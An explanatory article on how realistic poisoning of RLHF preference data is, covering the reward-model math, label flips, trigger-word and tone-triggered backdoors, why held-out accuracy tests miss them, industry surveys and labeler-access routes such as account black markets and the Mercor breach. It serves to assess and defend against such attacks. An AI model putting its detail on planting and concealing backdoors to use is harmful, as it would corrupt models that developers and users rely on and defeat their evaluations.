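# Poisoned preference data: how realistic the threat to reward models is

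## How preference data trains a model, and what an attacker would alter

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text. When asked a question, it may well reply with more questions, because on web pages one question often follows another. Developers turn the model into an assistant through further training, much of which relies on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The best-known way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

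Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. Developers use many of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes its own answers, and the training algorithm adjusts it toward the ones that score well.

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. In the standard pipeline, someone who tampers with preference pairs can influence the finished model's behaviour only through the reward model's scores. The severity of the attack therefore depends on how much the tampering changes those scores and how much the changed scores affect the finished model.

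### One pair, from prompt to policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is old but unusually well documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes who did what.

A customer types a request into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a recurring notice warns that the company may train on the text. Researchers remove near-duplicate prompts, cap each user at 200 and filter out personal details. Hired labelers write some of the prompts instead. A model then writes four to nine answers to each prompt, and a labeler ranks them. This model has usually had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate answers written by labelers. OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test.

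A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36. A labeler who reverses one such ranking produces 36 false labels.

OpenAI's researchers trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. For reinforcement learning they used 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and no human labels, because the reward model scored the policy's answers. No outsider controlled every part of a preference pair, since a model wrote the answers. Customers supplied prompts but had no say over labels, while labelers chose the labels and supplied some of the prompts.

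In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the same crowdworker writes the message and then chooses between two responses to it, so one person controls both the prompt and the label. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes later arrangements, in which vendors deliver human labels in weekly batches and chat applications collect ratings from their own users. Other language models also do the labeling, at less than a cent per judgement, while a human judgement costs a dollar or more.

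### What a flipped label does to the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs one number instead of the next word. Developers fit that number to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

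P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, since the differences stay the same. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

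loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0, and the labeler preferred A. The difference is 1.0, its sigmoid is 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Training lowers the loss further by increasing the difference. If an attacker flips the label to mark B as preferred, the difference becomes −1.0, its sigmoid is 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Training then lowers the loss by reducing A's score and raising B's.

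The flipped label also produces a larger update. The size of each update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite outcome, which is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the false one, a ratio of about 2.7. If A had led by three points instead of one, the ratio would have been 20. So a false label on an obvious case changes the reward model more than one on a close call, at least at first.

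That sounds alarming, but the honest pairs push back. Imagine a large set of near-identical pairs, 5% of which carry flipped labels. The total loss is lowest when the model gives the better answer a 95% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.9 points. The better answer still wins comfortably, and the attacker would have to flip more than half the labels to reverse the order. Real pairs are never identical, and a neural network generalises from each to many others, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it explains a good deal about how attackers design these attacks. Someone with few pairs needs a corner of the data where honest pairs are scarce, such as an obscure topic or a word that nobody else types. (How few pairs suffice in practice is a matter for experiment.)

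### From scores to behaviour

The reward model now stands in for the labelers. Most poisoning experiments on RLHF train the policy with an algorithm called PPO, short for proximal policy optimization. The aim of this stage is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer that the policy writes, r is the reward model's score and E is the average over prompts and answers. The starting model, π₀, is usually a frozen copy of the policy after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The policy is thus trained to earn high scores while staying close to the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already includes this penalty. Developers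 need it because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy trained hard enough against it drifts toward answers that read badly despite their high scores.

Lambert derives the objective's exact solution. The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β = 0.5 and the starting model writes the two answers from before equally often, A's one-point lead makes it about 7.4 times as likely as B. Poisoning that swaps the scores reverses this ratio, making B about 7.4 times as likely as A.

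The multiplication also limits an attacker, because an answer that the starting model would write once in a million tries rises only to roughly seven in a million, which is still practically never. PPO also learns only from answers that the policy produces, so a high score for an answer that never comes up has no effect. An attacker can therefore corrupt the reward model without corrupting the policy. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, expected RLHF to be harder to poison than SFT for much the same reason, since the attacker can neither choose nor label the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

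Developers may also repeat the whole cycle several times, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Each round gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the data, but also lets honest labelers mark down answers affected by earlier tampering, if they see them.

Some pipelines omit the reward model or the preference labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, so a false label acts on the policy itself. It uses the same minus-log-sigmoid loss, with β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) in place of the reward model's score. The loss still depends only on the gap between the two answers. As Lambert notes, the probability of both can fall while the gap widens, so training can favor an attacker's answer over its alternative without making the policy write it often. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't use preference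 labels. Instead, a program checks the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code, and returns 1 or 0. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that such training uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt, though models that learn to reason this way typically go through plenty of RLHF as well.

### What an attacker can alter

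Write access is the ability to add or change training records. It can be partial, because a preference pair consists of a prompt, answers and a label, and an attacker may be able to change only some of them.

An attacker who controls only the labels is limited to label flips, which mark the worse answer as preferred. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the internal features reward models use to judge safety, simulates this kind of poisoning, leaving every prompt and answer unchanged. A single flip is hard to tell from an honest difference of opinion, since the labelers Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

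In Anthropic's setup, annotators write the prompts as well as compare the responses, and Rando and Tramèr's attack relies on this. Their malicious annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful of the two responses as better. The model still generates the responses, so the attacker gains little from preferring either one if both are polite refusals.

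An ordinary user of a chat service may have similar control over prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) assumes this attacker, who cannot insert text into the training set. Instead, the attacker words the prompt so that the model sometimes produces the statement they want to plant, then gives it a thumbs-up when it does.

Someone who supplies or edits a whole dataset can also write the answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisons pairs for DPO so that each preferred answer shows the attacker's chosen behaviour and each rejected one does not. Control over the answers puts an attacker in the strongest position, because success no longer depends on luck and the label no longer has to be wrong. If the planted answer is also the better-written one, a reviewer who checks the label will agree with it.

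### What the attacker is after

The crudest aim is to make the reward model rank answers badly across the board. This can waste a developer's money and weeks of work, and it might suit a saboteur. But it tends to fail, because poor rankings show up in routine evaluation and the developer can discard the model. *SAFER* distinguishes this from narrower damage, in which the reward model no longer ranks answers reliably on safety but still ranks everyday conversation well.

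Another attacker might want to promote a brand, a political view or a false claim. The reward model then only has to score a certain kind of answer a little too high whenever the subject comes up. *GREAT* (2025) lists an earlier preference-poisoning attack that perturbs the preference signal to bias what the model writes, and the planted statements in *LLM Hypnosis* serve the same aim. The attack needs no trigger phrase, so everyone who asks about the subject gets the slanted answer. That reach makes the aim attractive, but it also makes the attack easier to notice.

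A backdoor is behaviour that poisoning plants and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the word, phrase or other feature of the prompt that switches it on. Sanderson and colleagues measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the final policy does what the attacker wanted. Rando and Tramèr aim for a backdoor of the most general sort, a word that unlocks harmful answers to any request whatever. For the reward model this comes down to two conditions:

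- without the trigger, score of harmful answer < score of harmless answer
- with the trigger, score of harmful answer > score of harmless answer

Their trigger is a fixed string of characters. *GREAT* instead bases its triggers on the emotional tone of a request, and earlier researchers used sentence structure and writing style. Any angry user can set off a backdoor triggered by an angry tone, while one triggered by a nonsense word works only for people who know the word.

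### Why an ordinary test can miss it

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of pairs kept out of training where the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. If no prompt in the test set contains the trigger, the test checks only the first of the two conditions above, and a model that is wrong on every triggered prompt can score as well as a clean one. A small drop in accuracy would also attract little notice, because honest labelers often disagree. General damage to the model does lower accuracy, but a bias toward a brand lowers it only if the test set covers that brand.

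*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which studies pretraining and supervised fine-tuning data, observes that typical evaluations of language models can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. In that setting, the attacker aims both to make the trigger work and to keep the backdoor hidden.

Developers often split a single collection of preference pairs at random into a training set and a test set. If the collection contains the attacker's pairs, some of them land in the test set with their flipped labels. A backdoored reward model agrees with those labels, so the backdoor slightly raises its test accuracy. To catch the backdoor, the developer would need prompts that contain the trigger, paired with honest labels, but at the outset only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

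## The dispute over whether attackers can write to the data

Researchers who test poisoning add the false preference pairs to the dataset themselves. A real attacker would first need write access to data that companies guard, and researchers disagree about how often anyone hostile could get it. Sceptics say that researchers who publish attacks simply assume this access. Others reply that many people handle preference data before a developer trains on it, and that few of them work for the developer.

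### Do developers control their data?

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) make the fullest sceptical case in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*. They compared the threat models in published attacks on language models, meaning the assumptions about who the attacker is and what they want, know and can change. Most of the papers assume the attacker can inject or modify training data, but few explain how. He and colleagues object that companies consider this data valuable and keep it private for legal and safety reasons. In their example, Meta's Llama models, much of the pretraining text comes from the web, where anyone can publish, though Meta filters it for unsafe and low-quality content. They argue that preference data is harder to reach because people produce and label it under the developer's supervision and the developer then cleans it.

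Even under a developer's supervision, hired labelers can write to the data because they choose the labels. He and colleagues acknowledge this later in the same paper. They write that an attacker could exploit a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or pose as an annotator and mislabel pairs. More subtly, an attacker could add ambiguous, subjective material that leads honest labelers to err in a consistent direction. Their complaint is therefore mainly about missing evidence, and they ask researchers to show that poison can enter a real dataset. For pretraining data, they cite work that does this by exploiting the timing of the Wikipedia snapshots that dataset builders take. For preference data, they describe the routes but cite no demonstration.

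Cleaning also protects preference pairs less well than web pages. A filter for unsafe or badly written text can't detect a flipped label, because the flip leaves both answers unchanged. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which poisons preference data for image generators, makes a similar point about filters that select pairs for a clear winner, good text and variety. Its poisoned pairs are designed to be clear-cut and cleanly worded, so those filters would tend to keep them. The sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to checks on the labelers themselves.

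### What 271 practitioners said about access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides survey evidence for the sceptical case. Between April and July 2023, the researchers surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data at all, and 6.6% (about 18 people) said that third parties could. A backdoor attacker also has to feed the trigger to the finished model. Only 4.7% (about 13 people) allowed third parties both to access the training data and to feed inputs to the model.

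Grosse and colleagues then compared these answers with the research literature. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attack altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three it altered more. Backdoor attacks tended to alter less, with 12 of 32 papers under 10%. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data that came from public sources as a rough measure of what an attacker could reach. Their respondents tended to take either none of their data from public sources or a great deal, and 10–30% was the least common range. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers overestimate what attackers can do, although every type of attack they studied fit some real systems.

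This is useful evidence about industry in general, but much weaker evidence about reward models. A third of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. More than half worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, roughly the size of a spreadsheet row or a very small image, so probably few of them were training chatbots. None of the 43 questions concerned preference data, and the review behind the 10–30% figure concentrated on computer vision.

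The wording of the access question also matters. The question was about third parties, and the possible answers were "accessible", "under access control", and "not accessible at all". A contractor who logs in with a password to label pairs could fit any of the three, depending on whether the respondent counts contractors as third parties. A respondent who took "third parties" to mean strangers would reasonably choose "not accessible at all", even though a hostile contractor could still flip labels.

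Grosse and colleagues themselves point out that someone may tamper with data at its public source before a company collects it. Among respondents whose training data was closed to third parties, only 47.1% used no public data, and 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. A developer who downloads a public preference dataset and then restricts access to it faces the same risk, because the data may have been altered before the download.

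The step from 6.6% to 4.7% matters even less for a public chatbot, because it removes systems that outsiders cannot query, and anyone can prompt a public chatbot. That leaves the first condition, access to the training data, which the survey measured across a population that includes very few developers of large language models.

The comparison of percentages is also less convincing than it once was. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the poisoning rate is a poor measure, because the same rate can succeed or fail depending on the size of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* supports their argument for pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training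 text. That figure can't be assumed to hold for reward models, which learn from a different kind of data, and Rando and Tramèr thought the rates that their own attack on RLHF needed were probably impractical. Still, an attacker may not need to poison as much as 10% of a dataset.

### Does later training dilute the poison?

He and colleagues have a second argument, which would hold even if access were easy. Someone who poisons one stage of training has no control over later stages. Poison in the instruction data used for SFT may fade once RLHF pushes the model toward answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken it further, as can good examples in the prompt.

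For preference data, however, the example counts against the sceptics. They expect RLHF to remove earlier poison, but preference poisoning corrupts RLHF itself, and less training follows to repair the damage. As described earlier, a corrupted reward model may not produce a corrupted policy, but that obstacle is separate from dilution.

Dilution looks unreliable. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a trigger made the model switch from English to German almost every time. At least 1,700 further training steps on clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and declined to generalize from them.

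*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that later training can strengthen a backdoor. The attacker poisons the model before reinforcement learning begins and never touches the data, reward function or training code used afterwards. The backdoor leads the model to send queries to an outside system, which can return answers crafted to influence the model as it trains. The attack is specialised and enters through SFT data, so it isn't direct evidence about false preferences. But it means a developer can't assume that clean training will remove an earlier backdoor.

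Another sceptical argument is that training with verifiable rewards gives an attacker no preference data to alter. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes such training as essentially robust to preference poisoning, on the assumption that one trusted party runs it. It makes an exception for decentralised projects, where untrusted machines generate the answers and can poison them. The protection also covers only what automatic checks can score, which excludes qualities such as tact and good judgement about when to refuse.

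### Reasons for concern, and how far they go

Developers outsource labeling, which is the most direct reason to expect that an attacker could gain access to the data. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 labelers had divided the ranking work equally, each would have controlled about 825 prompts, or 2.5% of the data. A sceptic can reply that controlling 10% would have taken four colluding labelers, and that in a workforce of a thousand, one person's equal share is only 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* takes a middle position, saying that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data but that the feasibility of doing so is "less well studied" than that of poisoning the web.

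Developers also reuse public preference datasets, so one alteration can reach everyone who downloads the altered copy. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, companies with more mature AI projects tended to take less of their data from public sources, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). If the same holds for preference data, the danger falls mostly on smaller companies, academic groups and hobbyists.

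An attacker needs only an account to submit ratings to a chat service, but the developer decides which ratings to use for training and how much weight to give them. Outsiders usually cannot see those decisions, which makes an attack harder to plan but also prevents outside researchers from confirming that the service is safe.

The last reason for concern is that corrupting a reward model may change the answers every user receives, whereas tricking one chatbot session produces only one bad answer. The effect can spread further when others fine-tune the model, and 48.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues said that they fine-tune models made by third parties. This is a sound point about how much harm a successful attack could do, but it doesn't make an attack more likely to succeed. The potential harm justifies spending money to check who has access to the data, even if the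 answer is reassuring.

### Industry surveys of poisoning

Papers on poisoning often open by saying that industry fears it more than any other attack on machine learning. The claim goes back to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), which reports interviews with staff at 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields. Ten organisations picked poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, and six picked model theft, the runner-up. The interviewers suggest that people may have been thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from Twitter users in 2016.

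The question was about impact, though, and an organisation can fear an attack that it thinks will never happen. One security analyst in the study named phishing and malware as the main threats and called attacks on machine learning "futuristic". Later papers ignored the distinction between impact and likelihood. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that companies were significantly more afraid of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, called it the "most feared threat". Ten answers out of 28, given before ChatGPT existed, are too little evidence for such broad claims.

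A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners about experience as well as concern. Two of them (1.4%) described poisoning. One account was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who were labeling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often explained that outsiders could not reach their data, but the employees in the one detailed case were authorized to work with it.

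Newer surveys are larger but no more reliable. Muncaster (2025), in *The state of information security report 2025*, reports that 26% of 3,001 security staff in Britain and the United States said their organisation had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year. The sponsor, which sells compliance software, announced in IO (2025) that one in four organisations had fallen victim. The 26% figure is more than 18 times the rate in the 2022 survey. Attacks may have increased, but it seems likelier that respondents to the two surveys were counting different things. The newer survey had no question about preference data, and an ordinary security team would struggle to confirm that anyone had poisoned a model. Another result also invites doubt, since 71% of respondents said their organisation had been fined over data protection within the year.

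Poisoning has meanwhile fallen in the ranking of security concerns. In *The Attack Surface*, a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, 34% of respondents named risks to model integrity such as poisoning. These risks ranked sixth of eight concerns, far behind the exposure of sensitive data at 61%. There is little academic research to compare with the vendors' figures. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. If that pattern holds more widely, a survey's ranking of threats depends considerably on its respondents' backgrounds.

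### What the lack of known attacks shows

Neither side cites a confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a commercial model through its preference data. A sceptic may take this as evidence that such attacks don't happen, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an attack is to become known.

Suppose a developer initially sees a 20% chance that someone has backdoored its model. If such a backdoor would have been discovered nine times in ten, seeing no sign of one should lower the estimate to about 2%. If it would have been discovered only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. A backdoor built to stay hidden is closer to the second case, especially if nobody has searched for it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, stresses that detection depends on what the defender has available. Much of the earlier work, for example,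 gives the defender a clean model of the same family for comparison, which a real developer may not have.

The known poisoning cases did damage that the public saw. Cinà and colleagues list two: Tay, and a group of extremists who mislabeled pictures to plant antisemitic results in Google's image search. A list of discovered attacks will tend to overrepresent obvious ones, and companies that find a subtle one have little reason to announce it.

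Still, the lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks aren't common, though it can't exclude a few. If 20 separate backdoors were in place and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, the chance that all 20 would stay hidden would be about 12%. The lack of known cases also counts fairly strongly against crude attacks, which routine tests tend to expose. Using a backdoor can expose it too, so one that attackers triggered every day would probably have been found by now. But the absence of evidence doesn't itself suggest a well-hidden attack, because a clean model would look the same.

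### What a successful experiment shows

Poisoning experiments measure what an attacker could do with write access to the preference data. They don't show whether an attacker could get that access, because the experimenters grant it to themselves. It is therefore a mistake to treat a successful experiment as proof of a practical threat.

Some papers state openly that they assume attackers can write to the data. *The Alignment Illusion* describes access to the crowdworkers who label image preferences as "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". Others barely discuss the assumption. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) calls its label-flip threat model "practically plausible" before turning to a theoretical analysis of DPO. Label flips are plausible because labelers control the labels, but an attack may also require choosing exactly which labels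 to flip, which a contractor who sees only an assigned batch cannot do.

Besides access to the data, many papers assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the poison in advance, as Fendley, Staley and colleagues observe in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that training details can matter a great deal when they repeated several attacks on image classifiers under conditions closer to ordinary practice. One attack's success rate fell from 88% to 19% when the victim randomly flipped and cropped its training images, which is a routine step. Another attack's rate fell from 69% to 18% against a more typical network. Developers of language models don't crop their training data, so these figures don't transfer, but attacks on language models may also depend on the victim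 training in a way that suits the attack.

An experiment can't settle the dispute in the sceptics' favour either, because if one attack fails, an attacker with the same access might succeed with a better one. Experiments are useful for identifying which kinds of access developers should guard most closely.

### Five questions for a particular case

Much of the dispute is about AI developers in general, and a general answer is of limited use to someone responsible for one reward model. Answering five questions would settle the matter for a particular pipeline. A well-supported no to any of the first three rules out the attack being considered.

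1. **Access:** who can add or change prompts, answers or labels? The answer should name actual roles and accounts, including contractors, vendors' staff and the developer's own employees, because "an attacker" is too vague to check.
2. **Quantity:** how many pairs could that person alter, and would that be enough to change the reward model's scores on the prompts they care about?
3. **Survival:** would the altered scores change what the policy writes, and would the change last through any later training?
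4. **Detection:** would someone notice the poisoned pairs, the reward model's odd scores or the finished model's behaviour, and would they notice before release?
5. **Motive:** would the result repay the attacker's time, money and risk of being caught, when a cleverly worded prompt might achieve the same thing for nothing?

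## Checking who can write: annotators, vendors, staff and AI systems

A developer can find out who has write access by tracing one preference pair from the writing of the prompt to the point where the training program reads the finished record. At each stage, the developer lists every account that could change the prompt, answers or label, then finds out who or what is using it. Identifying the user takes the most work, because the person who passed the identity check isn't always the person doing the labeling.

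Some people on the list never touch a pair. A project manager who rewrites the labeling instructions can change thousands of honest labels without editing one. Whoever assigns tasks decides which labeler sees which prompts, and whoever administers logins can give write access to somebody else. Leaving aside public datasets and user ratings, which let in complete outsiders, the list for a commercial pipeline looks roughly like this:

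| Who | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | Labels on an assigned batch, and prompts if the task includes writing them | The batch is small and somebody else picks it |
| One person with several accounts | Labels on many batches, sometimes with several votes on one pair | The platform may link the accounts |
| A reviewer of annotators' work | Which labels the vendor accepts and which annotators stay | Reviewers act only on work that others submit |
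| A vendor's manager | Instructions, task assignments and hiring for a whole project | The customer may check what arrives |
| Anyone with an administrator's login at the vendor | Any record stored on the vendor's systems | Some customers keep the records on their own systems |
| The developer's staff | Any record their permissions cover, and perhaps the filters and training code | Permissions, logs and colleagues |
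| An AI labeler | Labels, and sometimes answers, across a whole dataset | A person picks the model and writes its instructions |

### Annotators

How much of the data an annotator controls depends on the task. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Users write the prompts and ChatGPT writes the replies, so these contractors control only the ratings and critiques.

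That blocks Rando and Tramèr's attack in its original form, since their malicious annotator has to put a secret word in the prompt. A contractor could type the word into ChatGPT at home, but with more than 900 million users, they would be unlikely to be given that conversation to rate. Promoting a brand would be easier, because users would supply the relevant prompts and the contractor would only have to favour replies that praise it.

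A second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), appeared eight days later. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and many use AI for the work even though their employers forbid it. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, in which the employer questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about OpenAI's projects worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. Mercor said that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

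Other contractors catch AI use by looking for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI (too many dashes, for instance) and tasks finished suspiciously fast. Under the written rules, they must not use detection software, because it is considered unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell suspects what gave them away. When unsure, they post examples in Slack channels and ask colleagues for an opinion.

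These checks cover only how somebody worked, so an annotator who takes a normal amount of time, writes every critique by hand and prefers the wrong answer would pass them. Reviewers may have other ways to catch bad ratings, but the firings are not evidence that they would catch a careful attacker.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and sometimes picked the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times, the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. Deliberately flipping labels to damage a model ordinarily counts as data poisoning, so this is the closest to a confession among the known cases. However, it is one anonymous person's word, and that person wanted only to make the model worse, without planting a trigger or targeting a topic.

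The contractor doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating, and some arithmetic supports the doubt. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would be expected if each independently picked the better answer about 84% of the time. If one labeler in 300 instead always picked the worse answer, and workloads were equal, the share of labels favouring the better answer would fall from 83.9% to 83.6%, which is far too little to reverse a reward model's rankings.

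Most bad labels occur without sabotage. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 US data workers by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity. About 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

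In the same survey, 36% of the workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, which is a possible motive for sabotage. The labelers in the one poisoning case that Grosse and colleagues describe in detail had the same grievance. But many people who resent their work still do it properly, and a union's survey may attract workers who are more aggrieved than most.

### One person, many accounts

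An attacker who needs to control more data than one annotator labels can recruit accomplices or open more accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that makes extra accounts easier to get. The accounts traded are mainly on Outlier, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI, but also on similar platforms.

The trade in accounts exists because Outlier pays different rates in different countries. Someone in Spain or Canada signs up with a real name, phone number, identity document and tax details. A worker in Kenya then logs in through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from a home in the account owner's country, and the two split the pay. One worker said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. The identity check can therefore correctly verify the account owner without identifying the person choosing the labels.

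The size of the market is harder to determine. One dealer said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. Another man, who said he ran a team of labelers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Both were talking to strangers they hoped to do business with, so their numbers may be unreliable. When a reporter tried to buy an account, the seller took $100, demanded another $50 and delivered nothing. In a separate test, the reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they didn't get past that check. Workers provided better evidence by showing the reporters Canadian and Italian accounts they had used.

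Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it deactivates fraudulent accounts. It did not answer directly when asked whether the people doing the tasks were the people who had signed up. The blocked accounts suggest that its checks catch some people working under accounts that others opened, and an Outlier worker in Germany said the company had begun banning far more people.

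Whether forty accounts would matter depends on the size of the workforce. If every account labeled the same number of pairs, forty would supply 0.4% of the labels in a workforce of ten thousand but 10% in a workforce of 400. If three randomly chosen accounts judged each pair by majority vote, a person holding 40 of the 400 would control the majority on only about 3% of pairs. A person with one account could never control the majority, so the extra accounts would add that ability as well as a larger share of the labels.

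Scale AI grew faster than its checks on contributors, as its work for Google shows. In 2025 the magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a program for Google that was meant to employ specialists. According to the documents and former workers, as summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models between March 2023 and April 2024. Many were paid, and some whom Scale AI had caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, said there were no background checks and recalled that the team assigning workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group.

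Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents and the denial can both be largely right, because spam can overrun a platform without reaching the finished dataset. The story doesn't establish how much of the spam Google trained on. The spammers were after money, but if some had wanted to plant a false preference, there were no background checks to stop them.

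### Vendors: the Mercor breach

A vendor's computers may hold the work of thousands of annotators, so a single stolen login could be more useful to an attacker than dozens of labeling accounts. The best-documented break-in began with LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI models from many companies. According to LiteLLM, as TechInformed reports, two malicious versions appeared on 24 March 2026 after hackers took over a maintainer's account. The hackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code.

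A group called TeamPCP planted the malicious code, which searched any machine that installed it for passwords and access keys and sent them to the hackers. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

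The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) itemises the haul from court filings and the hackers' claims:

- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a 211-gigabyte database of users
- about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents

Customers also worried that the thieves might have learned how each of them selects and labels its data, because Mercor works for several competing AI companies. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, a spokesperson confirmed in a statement carried by PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating and that Google was understood to be assessing the damage.

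In June, Mercor (2026) announced the results of its own investigation, conducted with help from outside forensics firms. It said that the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that the effect on customers' information was also very limited because many customers use their own platforms. Mercor added that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review, which is hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

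These accounts all describe theft, and none contains evidence that anyone altered a prompt, an answer or a label. The attackers probably weren't trying to poison data, because the malware collected credentials and an extortion gang needs files it can threaten to publish. But Mercor's announcement doesn't address whether data was altered, and a login that lets a thief copy records often lets the thief edit them too. It remains unknown whether the stolen logins gave anyone write access to preference pairs.

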